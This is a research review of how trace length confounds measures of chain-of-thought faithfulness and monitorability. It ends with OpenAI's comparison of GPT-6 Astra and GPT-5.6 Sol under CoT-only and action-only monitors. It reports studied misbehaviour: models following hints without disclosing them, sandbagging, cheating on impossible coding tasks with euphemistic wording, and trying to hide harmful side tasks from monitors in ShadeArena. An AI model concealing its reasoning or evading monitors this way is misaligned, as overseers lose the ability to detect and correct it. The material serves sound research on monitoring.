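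*Lie to Me* doesn't settle whether unfaithful traces are longer. Its methods section lists a comparison of median lengths for faithful and unfaithful traces, but its results give only one median per model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the second-shortest median trace, at 951 tokens, and the second-highest faithfulness, at 84.9%. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest, at 3,818 tokens, and ranked tenth of twelve in faithfulness. Young sees no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness. A comparison between models could easily miss one, because differences in training affect both how much a model writes and what it discloses.

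In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), Young searched the traces and final answers separately for keywords linked to each hint. The median trace was 4,832 tokens long when keywords appeared in both the trace and the answer, 4,276 when they appeared only in the trace, and 4,348 when they appeared in neither. Traces that never named the hint were about as long as those that did. However, these medians pool all 12 models, so differences within individual models could cancel out. Within models, Young found no difference in length, but compared only traces that named the hint.

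All three medians are higher than the median for any model in *Lie to Me*. If the two papers count tokens the same way, the cases where a hint succeeds have unusually long traces. That would make sense if hints work best on hard questions, and it would mean the third step of the test already selects for length.

Chua and Evans compared attempts at the same question and got the opposite result from Chen and colleagues. They sampled each model ten times on questions where a cue had changed its answer, then compared pairs of responses that gave the same answer but differed in whether they credited the cue. The shorter response was the unfaithful one in 69% of pairs for a Gemini reasoning model, 73% for DeepSeek-R1 and 82% for a Qwen reasoning model. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

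Differences between questions could explain why longer traces admit to using hints less often. In an invented example, a hint changes a model's answer on 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The model writes 1,000 tokens on each easy question and admits to using the hint on 60 of them. It writes 4,000 tokens on each hard question and admits to using the hint on 20. A higher effort setting then doubles the length of every trace and raises the number of admissions to 70 on the easy questions and 30 on the hard ones.

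| | Hint credited | Average length, hint credited | Average length, hint not credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal effort | 80 of 200 (40%) | 1,750 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| Higher effort | 100 of 200 (50%) | 3,800 tokens | 6,200 tokens |

Unfaithful traces are much longer than faithful ones at both effort settings, yet making the model write more also makes it acknowledge the hint more often. The average lengths compare traces grouped by whether they acknowledge the hint, and most of the unfaithful traces come from hard questions, so the difference in length may reflect difficulty. Comparing the same questions at both settings shows the effect of extra reasoning.

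Crediting a hint could also shorten a trace. A model that openly defers to the professor can stop there, while one that doesn't must argue for a wrong option. This would make unfaithful traces longer than faithful ones even on the same question, but judging by the pairs that Chua and Evans collected, something else usually outweighs any such effect.

### More attempts and more effort

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace is a short verbal summary of a large computation, so it can leave out a real influence without misdescribing the rest. Some traces that fail the hint test count as faithful under tests that cut or alter them. Zaman and Srivastava predicted that if traces are merely incomplete, a larger inference budget should produce more mentions of the hint.

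Their larger budget gives the model more attempts at each question but does not lengthen the traces. They considered raising the token limit but judged it unreliable, because a model may still stop early. Forcing it to continue could make it produce text unlike anything it saw in training.

They took 128 samples per question from three small models without reasoning training. Suppose that $n$ of these samples switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint. The score for that question is

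$$\text{faithful@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples drawn from the $n$ mentions the hint. They then averaged this over questions, leaving out those with fewer than 16 switched samples.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's gemma-3-4b-it scored almost 0.9 at $k=16$, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. The score barely rose with $k$ when the hint was an answer in metadata tags or black squares marking the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a rising score as a sign of incompleteness and a flat one as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness.

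That reading seems too generous to the models, because the score rises with $k$ whenever a model mentions the hint some of the time. If a model mentioned it in 13% of its traces on every question, it would score $1-0.87^{16}$, or 0.89, at $k=16$, but someone who reads one trace per question would see no mention of it 87% of the time. A high score shows that the model can mention the hint, but the ordinary faithfulness rate is more relevant to an overseer who sees each answer once. Neither figure shows what would happen if the traces were longer.

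In an experiment with effort settings, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted cues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*). There were four conditions. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, and it either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from sources such as emails and notes. A judge model decided whether the trace stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference.

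Their main outcome in the effort analysis is the unverbalized adoption rate, the share of cued cases in which the answer follows the preference but the trace doesn't record the decision. It equals

$$\text{UAR}=\text{CFR}\times(1-\text{VCR}),$$

where CFR is the share of answers that follow the cue and VCR is the share of those answers whose traces state the decision. Unverbalized adoption can fall because the model follows fewer cues or because it discloses more of its decisions, so a study needs to report which of the two changed.

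In both gpt-oss models and all four conditions, unverbalized adoption fell with each increase in effort. From medium to high effort, gpt-oss-120b's average trace grew about sixfold, and unverbalized adoption fell by 4.9 to 11.7 percentage points. The models followed the cues about as often as before, so most of the drop occurred because more traces included the decision to follow them.

Results for the other models were less consistent. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear fall in any condition, and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, showed one in a single condition. Their effort settings changed trace length much less, by a factor of at most 1.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.7 for Inkling, so a larger change might still have an effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved mainly when the cue was in the user's message. GLM 5.2's traces stayed about the same length at every setting, so its results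 can't be used to test the effect of length.

Trace length is also a poor guide to disclosure across model families. At their lower effort settings, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling wrote shorter traces than gpt-oss-120b did at high effort, yet they had somewhat lower unverbalized adoption. Someone choosing a model to monitor could therefore pick the one with the longest traces and get less disclosure.

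The gpt-oss result is the best evidence here that making a model reason for longer increases acknowledgment. But Gema and colleagues can't tell whether the longer traces contain more real disclosure, more stock phrases about the user's preferences, or just more text in which the judge can find a match. If the last explanation is right, longer reasoning raises the measured rate of acknowledgment without making the model disclose more.

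### Mention by chance

More text can raise the rate of mention even if the model becomes no more open about its reasons. Suppose, as an invented example, that each sentence in a trace has a 2% chance of naming the hint, independently of the others. The chance that a trace of $n$ sentences names it at least once is

$$1-(1-0.02)^n.$$

This gives 33% for a trace of 20 sentences and 87% for one of 100. The longer trace is far more likely to pass a test that looks for any mention, even though each of its sentences is no more likely to name the hint. Sentences in a real trace aren't independent, since a model that has named the professor once will often do so again. This dependence makes the increase with length less steep but doesn't remove it.

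Mentioning a hint is weaker evidence than crediting it. A model may mention the hint while restating the prompt or before rejecting the suggestion. To credit the hint, it has to present it as a reason for its answer. Longer traces have more opportunities to do this too, but a judge looking for credit has to consider how the model reached its conclusion, so a stray sentence is less likely to be enough.

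Chua and Evans's main finding is that reasoning models are more faithful than models without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence of the professor's opinion in 59% of the cases where that opinion had changed its answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. But the reasoning models in the study often wrote traces two to five times as long as those of the other models, so they may have mentioned the hint more often by chance, because they listed more factors.

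To test this objection, Chua and Evans told the judge not to count a trace that merely repeated the cue. They also measured precision, or how often the cue had changed the answer when the judge credited a trace with acknowledging it. They combined precision with the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledged the cue to get an F1 score, and compared this with the score of a model that acknowledges cues at random. The reasoning models did significantly better than this baseline on all but two types of cue, which they rarely acknowledged.

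These checks show that acknowledgment depends on whether the cue had an effect, which wouldn't happen if models listed factors at random. But the checks don't compare traces of equal length. A model could acknowledge only real influences and still do so more often because it writes more.

A rough calculation suggests that length accounts for only part of the gap. If DeepSeek-V3's 7% reflected a constant chance of acknowledging the cue per unit of text, the rate would be 14 to 30% for traces two to five times as long. DeepSeek-R1's 59% is well above that range. But a constant chance is a strong assumption, and only a comparison of traces of similar length would remove the need for it.

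Cases where the hint didn't change the model's answer would make a useful control for chance mentions of the hint. At each trace length, a researcher could compare how often models mention the hint in these cases and in cases where it did change their answer. If both rates rose together as traces lengthened, much of the increase would be unrelated to the hint's influence.

### Classifiers that disagree, and their response to length

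The classifier in the final step can affect the result as much as the choice of model does. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from the 12 models. The first used 38 text patterns, such as "professor" followed by "believes", and passed any trace that matched a pattern for its hint. This classified 74.4% of traces as faithful. The second also sent the traces without a match to a panel of three language models, which raised the total to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the answer depended on the hint and rated 69.7% of traces faithful.

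The disagreement was greatest for hints that cited a professor's opinion. The patterns and panel together passed 97.3% of these traces, and Sonnet passed 53.9%. In 883 cases the combined method passed a trace that Sonnet rejected, while the reverse happened only twice. In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and reports arriving at B as well. The text patterns match the mention of the professor, but Sonnet classifies the argument as independent of the professor's suggestion. For hints about an automated grader, the two methods differed by only 2.9 percentage points.

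Trace length could influence both methods, in opposite directions. A longer trace gives the text patterns more chances to match. Young limited false matches by checking the patterns against runs without hints. The keyword lists in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* are looser. They include "source" for metadata hints and "evaluation" for grader hints, which could easily appear in an unrelated argument. If most matches were accidental, traces without a keyword should have been clearly shorter than the rest, but they weren't.

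The language-model judges may instead miss acknowledgments in long traces because they received only part of the text. Young cut each trace to 4,000 characters for the panel and gave Sonnet up to 8,000, taken from the beginning and end. At roughly four characters per token, the median trace from OLMo-3-7B-Think would be about 15,000 characters long, so Sonnet would have received around half of it. The median trace from MiniMax-M2.5, at 827 tokens, would have fitted within both limits. The patterns could therefore have matched an acknowledgment in the middle of a long trace that Sonnet never received.

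The table lists the three models with the longest median traces and the three with the shortest, and gives the share of traces that each classifier rated as faithful.

| Model | Median trace (tokens) | Patterns only | Patterns and panel | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 3,818 | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,888 | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
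| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 951 | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 827 | 85.5% | 91.2% | 73.1% |

If length affected the classifiers in this way, the combined method's scores should exceed Sonnet's by more when traces are long. The average gap is larger for the three wordiest models (14.9 points) than for the three tersest (8.4 points). But the gap varies so much within each group, from −9.1 to +30.6 points among the wordy models alone, that six models can't establish a trend. The ranking of models also depends on the classifier, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the twelve under the combined method and seventh under Sonnet.

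Young writes that classifier sensitivity may interact with trace length "in ways not yet characterized". None of these studies reports how often models acknowledge hints at matched trace lengths, whether between models, effort settings or classifiers. The pairs from Chua and Evans hold the question and answer fixed but let length vary, so they can't show what difference remains at equal lengths. Young has published the traces, their token counts and the labels from all three classifiers, so at least the comparisons between models and classifiers could be made without rerunning a model.

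## Faithfulness measured by cutting or altering the trace

Hint tests check whether a trace mentions a known influence on the answer. Another group of tests checks whether the trace itself influences the answer, by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes with it. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran four such tests on a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks:

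1. Early answering cuts the trace off after some number of sentences and asks for an answer at once. If the model already gives its final answer, the rest of the trace made no difference to it.
2. Adding mistakes replaces one sentence with a wrong version and lets the model continue from there. An unchanged answer suggests that the model ignored the altered sentence.
3. Paraphrasing has a second model, which can't see the question, reword the opening of the trace. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the original wording carried hidden information.
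4. The filler test replaces the whole trace with dots. A rise in accuracy over no trace at all would suggest that the model uses the extra tokens for computation that its trace doesn't describe.

Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, and filler didn't raise it. The filler result does not hold for newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when it had to answer without reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* found that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 carry out multi-step reasoning over dots or counting sequences. Cutting a trace therefore removes computation as well as content, and a changed answer could be due to either.

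### The area over the early-answering curve

Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence, from none to all of them, and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as with the full trace. They plotted this rate of agreement against the share of the trace provided, and summarized each benchmark by the area over the curve (AOC):

$$\mathrm{AOC}=\sum_n w_n\left(1-\int_0^1 m_n(x)\,dx\right).$$

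Here $w_n$ is the share of traces with $n$ sentences, and $m_n(x)$ is the rate of agreement for those traces when the model sees only the first fraction $x$ of the trace. A high score means answers kept changing until late in the trace, which Lanham and colleagues treat as a sign of greater faithfulness. AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, scored highest at 0.44, and an easy set of school science questions scored lowest at 0.02. The score was largely unrelated to how much the trace improved accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-highest score (0.26), although reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one point.

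Length affects the measurement because $x$ is a fraction of the trace. In an invented example, two traces both settle on their final answer at step 5, but one has 10 steps and the other has 100.

| | 10-step trace | 100-step trace |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to settle the answer | 5 | 5 |
| Steps written afterwards | 5 | 95 |
| Area over the curve | about 0.5 | about 0.05 |

The area is roughly $s/n$ for a trace of $n$ steps whose answer settles at step $s$. The longer trace scores a tenth as much, even though both answers settle at the same step.

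This made little difference in 2023, when the traces averaged four sentences and 89% of them had between three and six. Lanham and colleagues also plotted traces of three, four, five and six sentences separately, which is a form of length matching. The final score isn't length-matched, because its weights $w_n$ average over whatever lengths the model wrote. A model that starts writing longer traces can therefore get a different score even if its score at each length stays the same.

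Reasoning models now write far longer traces, but newer metrics still measure position as a fraction of trace length. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) computes the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of the trace shown. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) includes an early commitment rate, the share of cases in which the model is already confident of an answer by the midpoint of its trace. Extra checking at the end of a trace moves the midpoint later, so the model appears to commit earlier even if it found the answer in the same way.

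### Whether later checking is unfaithful

Whether to use a share of the trace or a number of steps depends on the question. A developer who wants to stop generation early needs to know what share of the text comes after the answer has settled. Even then, the average of the two invented scores, 0.275, would mislead, because only 10 of the 110 steps (9%) were needed. The number of steps better measures how much reasoning an answer took. It also suits comparing two models on the same questions, though a wordy model may spread the same work over more steps.

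Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied early answering to three open reasoning models. They identified the sentence that most raised the model's confidence in its answer, which they call the commitment boundary. It came after 13 to 23% of the tokens in a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark. These percentages alone don't show whether Gemma committed to its answer after fewer tokens or wrote more afterwards.

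They also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the altered numbers came after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is biased towards unchanged answers when the later text is altered, because those runs still contained the intact reasoning that had produced the answer, while the others ended at the boundary and contained only the altered reasoning. The later text still had some effect, since altering half its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

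Much of the text after a first answer is checking. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of these checks left the answer unchanged. Across eight models, the checks used 16.8 to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5%. Models also checked more on easier problems, so a score based on the share of the trace that affects the answer will tend to rate traces on easy problems as less faithful. A similar effect appears between models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), the two models with the highest share of redundant text, QwQ and Qwen3, wrote very long traces that ended mostly in needless checking.

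A trace can be faithful even if it includes checks that leave the answer unchanged. Someone who adds up a bill twice, gets the same total and reports both sums has described the process accurately, and the second sum could have exposed an error. Checks on intermediate steps often expose errors, and *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that they raised the share of correct steps from 64% to 84%. Checks on a finished answer seem much less useful. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found only five wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1 corrected this way, and all five corrections concerned formatting.

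A reasoning trace is misleading when it reads as undecided after the model has already reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, especially on easy MMLU questions. They could read the final answer from the models' internal activity long before a monitor could infer it from the trace. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, more of the reasoning seemed genuine.

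Early answering is a poor test for this kind of unfaithfulness, whichever unit it uses. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared its early commitment rate with a measure of whether the text reaches the answer at the same time as the model does internally. The correlation across 56 model-benchmark combinations was only 0.048. A model can settle on an answer early and state it immediately, which makes the rest of the trace redundant but not misleading.

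### Comparing answers with and without a trace

Cutting every trace at every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by measuring how often each gave the same answer with and without a trace. They treated frequent agreement as a sign of unfaithfulness. On six of the eight benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often. Larger models changed their answers less often, which suggested that reasoning becomes less faithful as models become more capable.

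Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models and partly replicated the result. The Pythia models showed the same pattern, but with the turning point at 1 billion parameters. The Llama 2 models changed their answers less as size increased from 7 billion parameters, the smallest size. The FLAN-T5 models showed no trend on their own.

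Bentham and colleagues suspected that weak models agreed with themselves because they favoured a particular letter, such as A, whatever the question. They therefore measured how often a model without a trace chose the same letter after the answer options had been shuffled, and divided by that rate:

$$\text{normalized unfaithfulness}=\frac{P(\text{same answer with and without a trace})}{P(\text{same letter after shuffling, without a trace})}.$$

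Normalizing the score made the small Pythia models look much less unfaithful relative to the others. It also linked the score strongly to accuracy, which explained 74% of the variation in the normalized score, compared with 2.5% in the raw one. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the score is too crude to measure faithfulness, since it would make accurate models unfaithful almost by definition.

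Part of that link comes from the formula itself. Suppose one model always picks A, and another always finds the right answer among four options, with or without a trace. Both have a raw score of 1. After shuffling, the first model still picks the same letter every time, so its normalized score is 1. The second picks the same letter only when the right answer lands in the same position, which happens a quarter of the time, so its normalized score is 4. The normalization corrects for a preference for certain letters, but it doesn't adjust for accuracy or length.

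Neither version of the score includes length, but question difficulty can still make the score correlate with length. A model is more likely to answer an easy question correctly without reasoning, and its traces on easy questions are usually short. Short traces would then look less faithful than long ones even if length had no effect.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found that a related measure, how much answers shift when access to the trace is blocked, can rank models in the wrong order. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, but blocking access to the trace shifted Qwen's answers less. They argue that a faithful trace must meet three conditions: the answer depends on it, it contains enough to predict the answer, and it captures everything in the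 prompt that affected the answer. Tests that cut or alter the trace mainly check the first condition.

### The reasoning horizon

A score for each step can show where in the trace the influence lies. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They define that preference, $LD$, as the gap between the model's raw score for the correct answer and its highest raw score for any other, scaled to allow comparison between models. The effect of altering step $k$ is

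$$\mathrm{NLDD}(k)=\frac{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{altered at }k}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100.$$

A value of 100 means that the preference has vanished, and a negative value means that it has grown. The reasoning horizon is the step with the highest average value, excluding the first step. It is unrelated to matched reasoning horizons, which are stopping points that the experimenter sets.

Ye and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 traces from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, Dyck-n and PrOntoQA. In Dyck-n, the model must give the next closing bracket in a sequence. In PrOntoQA, it must chain together rules about invented categories ("every wumpus is a zumpus"). Ye and colleagues report that the horizon falls at 70 to 85% of the chain, and that later steps have little or even negative effect. The table gives each horizon and its position as a share of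 the chain.

| Benchmark | Steps in chain | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Dyck-n | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons lie between 70 and 85%. Two others are at the last step, which leaves no later steps in which influence could decay. The paper also lists six steps for GSM8K in one place and eight in another. With six steps, the GSM8K horizons would be at 83 to 100%.

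The horizon comes at a later step in the benchmarks with longer chains, so influence doesn't seem to run out after a fixed number of steps. But each benchmark has only one chain length, and the tasks differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from these results whether decay follows a step's relative position, the total length of the chain or the kind of task. One could test this by generating PrOntoQA problems with 4, 8 and 16 steps. If decay follows relative position, the horizon should stay at the same fraction of the chain.

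Ye and colleagues kept the altered text within two tokens of the original's length and excluded versions to which the model assigned a much lower probability. These limits make it unlikely that an oddly long or garbled step caused the effect. They don't cover the deletion, which removes 14 steps when the altered step is the second of 16 but only one when it is the fifteenth. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low value may also mean that the steps before the altered one were already enough.

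Length also affects one of their supporting measures, the directness of Llama's hidden-state path, which is the ratio that Gjølbye and colleagues studied. They interpret its steady fall as progressive refinement, but a longer path would lower the ratio anyway.

### Keeping only correct answers

Ye and colleagues kept only traces with correct answers, to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task. This is common practice, but it changes which traces the score covers and can leave very few to score. Gemma's accuracy on Dyck-n was 0%, so it is unclear which traces produced its reported score of about 12 on that benchmark.

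Pan and Pan give a formula for the size of the resulting error. In their results, GLM-5.3 correctly solved 75% of problems with one editable operation and 30% of those with eleven. Keeping only correct answers therefore raised the share of one-operation problems in the sample from 11.5% to 16.7% and cut the share of eleven-operation problems from 10.3% to 6.0%. Three other models also scored higher on correct answers than on all answers, by 1.6 to 6.0 percentage points, although two of these gaps could be due to chance.

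Controlling for difficulty by comparing problems with the same number of operations would not remove the bias. GLM-5.3's score was still 7.0 to 8.5 points higher on correct answers for problems with five, seven or eight operations. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace where the test allows it, and otherwise stating which traces the score covers.

When correct traces are also shorter, the filter distorts any score that depends on length. Take the two invented traces that settle at step 5, and suppose that a model writes each kind equally often. The 10-step traces are right 90% of the time and the 100-step traces 50% of the time. The average area score is 0.275 over all traces, but among correct ones it is

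$$\frac{0.9\times0.5+0.5\times0.05}{0.9+0.5}=0.34.$$

The model looks more faithful after filtering, though every answer took the same five steps. A score that counted the steps needed would be 5 with or without the filter. Filtering also removes few long traces from a model that is nearly always right but many from a less accurate one, so it can create a gap between two models that need the same number of steps.

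Keeping only traces with correct answers can also exclude most of the unfaithful ones. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic detection methods with human annotations and found that 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers. It scored each method by the probability that it ranks an unfaithful trace above a faithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The purpose-built metrics scored 0.63 to 0.67 on correct answers, but none was detectably better than guessing on wrong ones. A language-model judge scored higher, with 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. A metric validated only on correct answers will therefore look more reliable than it is.

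Scalena and colleagues instead dropped questions that the model could answer correctly without a trace, or where the trace added little confidence. The model had settled on an answer to many of these questions before the first step, so excluding them makes commitment look later than it would across all questions. Their figures cover questions on which reasoning helped, so they aren't directly comparable with those from the correct-only studies, which cover questions the model could solve.

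### Scoring faithfulness and efficiency separately

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose separate scores for faithfulness and efficiency. A language model first turns the trace into a graph that shows which earlier steps logically support each later step. They then measure how strongly the model's prediction of each step, and of the answer, depends on the steps before it. They divide this dependence in two ways:

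| | Steps that lead to the answer | Steps off the path to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on supporting steps | faithful and efficient | faithful but inefficient |
| Dependence on other earlier steps | unfaithful but efficient | unfaithful and inefficient |

Unfaithfulness is the bottom row's share of the total, and inefficiency is the right-hand column's share. Under this scheme, a redundant check counts as inefficient, but counts as unfaithful only if the model relied on something other than the steps the check appears to use. An area score based on early answering would penalize the trace either way.

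To test the scores, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B an expert's endorsement of its answer and told it not to acknowledge the endorsement. Unfaithfulness at the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH. Telling the model to avoid redundant reasoning cut inefficiency from 36% to 18% and average length from 601 to 481 tokens. Telling it to elaborate on the off-path steps raised them to 49% and 968 tokens. Inefficiency thus moved with length, as expected when the added or removed text is mostly redundant. Neither score had a consistent relationship with correctness across models and datasets, unlike the normalized score of Bentham and colleagues.

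Length can still affect the faithfulness score. A step late in a long trace comes after many steps that don't logically support it, and the formula adds up the model's dependence on all of them. That sum cannot shrink as the trace gets longer, but the total dependence grows too, so the ratio could rise or fall. The average response length in these tests was also at most about 1,400 tokens, a small fraction of what reasoning models write on hard questions. A comparison between a terse model and a wordy one would still need to match their traces on length.

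## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol compared at equal trace length

In September 2026, OpenAI compared the monitorability of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes much shorter traces, so the company compared them at similar trace lengths as well as at the same effort setting. Astra is clearly harder to monitor at the same effort, but at similar lengths most of the difference disappears on some tests and persists on others.

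### The tests and the score

Both models took a suite of tests that OpenAI had introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each test the model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and OpenAI checks that answer against a grader's labels. The suite contains three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests make a controlled change, such as adding a hint to the prompt, and ask whether the change influenced the model's answer.
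- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask about some measurable property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

OpenAI also varied what the monitor was given. A CoT-only monitor gets the task and the trace. An action-only monitor gets the task, the model's tool use and its final output. A full-context monitor gets all of these. All three monitors were GPT-5.6 Sol at a high effort setting.

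The score, g-mean², combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property in which the monitor reports it, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without the property that the monitor correctly clears. The g-mean is the geometric mean of the two, so its square is their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\mathrm{TPR}\times\mathrm{TNR}.$$

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that guesses at random has an expected score of at most 0.25. If only 5% of runs involve cheating, a monitor that flags nothing would still have a plain accuracy of 95%.

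Intervention tests need an extra step, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe how the suite deals with this. They sample each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, and estimate the hint's total effect as

$$\widehat{TE}=\hat p_1-\hat p_0,$$

where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the shares of samples that show the behaviour with and without the hint. If a hint raises the share from 20% to 60%, the effect is 0.4. Only two thirds of the hinted answers are then due to the hint, and the score uses this ratio, $\widehat{TE}/\hat p_1$.

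These estimates are noisy, so a hint that does nothing will appear to have a positive effect on about half of the questions, and no monitor can detect an influence that isn't there. Guan and colleagues therefore use 18 of the 30 samples in each group to decide whether a question counts, and the other 12 to score it. Using the same samples for both would inflate the measured effect for questions that qualified by luck. A question counts if its estimated effect is more than 1.96 times the standard error. A rise from 4 to 11 of the 18 samples is enough, but 4 to 8 is not.

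The filter overturned an earlier result, in which the score on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, seemed to fall late in a training run. By then the model had almost stopped sandbagging on these questions, so the monitor was marked down for missing sandbagging that mostly hadn't happened. With the filter, too few questions qualify from about step 600 onwards to report a score.

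The filter keeps questions on which the hint clearly influenced the model being tested, so Astra and Sol may be scored on different questions. Matching the two models on trace length doesn't correct for that.

### Plotting the score against length

At medium effort, Astra writes much less text than Sol, so comparing them at that setting mixes how much the models write with how revealing their writing is. To separate the two, OpenAI runs each model at several effort settings and plots g-mean² against trace length, with one point per setting. Scores generally rise with length, and the vertical distance between the two curves is the difference in the models' scores at a given length.

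Each point covers a whole test, so a comparison between the curves might pair Astra at high effort with Sol at low effort on the same set of tasks. This largely avoids the difficulty bias that comes with matching individual traces.

The plots use average trace length, which can hide very different spreads. A model that often writes nothing can have the same average as one that always writes a moderate amount, if its other traces are long.

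A shift in the mix of trace lengths can change a model's overall g-mean² even if its score is the same at every length. In an invented example, a monitor has a TPR of 50% and a TNR of 90% on short traces, and a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 50% on long ones, so it scores 0.45 on each. If half of the positive cases and half of the negative ones have long traces, both rates are 70% overall and the score is 0.49. A difference in g-mean² is therefore harder to divide into a part due to length and a part due to everything else than it would be with a simple detection rate. OpenAI attributes most of the gap between Astra and Sol to shorter traces, but doesn't give a figure.

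### Where the gap closes and where it persists

OpenAI found that, at medium effort, a CoT-only monitor scored lower with Astra than with Sol on almost every test. Astra's traces were substantially shorter than Sol's at this setting, and more of them were empty or nearly empty.

Astra's average score across the suite is also lower than Sol's at most matched trace lengths, though the gap narrows as traces get longer. Three tests account for much of this narrowing. In ShadeArena, the model pursues a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. Impossible Coding Tasks tempt the model to get around a constraint it should respect. Health Queries: Missing Evidence is one of two tests built on medical questions. The table compares Astra with Sol on each.

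| Test | At longer matched lengths | At short matched lengths, without empty traces |
|---|---|---|
| ShadeArena | gap largely closes | slightly lower |
| Health Queries: Missing Evidence | gap largely closes | not lower |
| Impossible Coding Tasks | gap closes, with Astra slightly ahead | lower |

On Impossible Coding Tasks, the remaining gap at short lengths is mostly due to the monitor's threshold for suspicious reasoning. Wording also contributes, since Astra describes its workarounds in mildly euphemistic terms, while Sol more often writes openly that it is bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment. The monitor is Sol itself, which could also contribute to the gap because Sol may interpret its own writing more easily. Repeating the test with a monitor from another developer would show whether this matters.

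Astra scores lower than Sol on Destructive Actions and Health Queries: Patient Opinion, even when its traces are long. OpenAI found that the intervention shifted Astra's answers while the trace gave a seemingly independent reason for them. More text of this kind doesn't help a monitor much. Young's classifiers disagreed most over traces like these.

A CoT-only score can also miss information that the model discloses outside its chain of thought. On Patient Opinion, Astra's final answers cited the intervention more often than Sol's, so an action-only monitor did better with Astra. The same was true of GPQA Encoded, and OpenAI regards both as real improvements. Astra's action-only scores were higher across the suite as a whole, but some of the gains are less reassuring. On ShadeArena at high effort, Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding what it had done, and OpenAI found no sign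 that it was less inclined to try.

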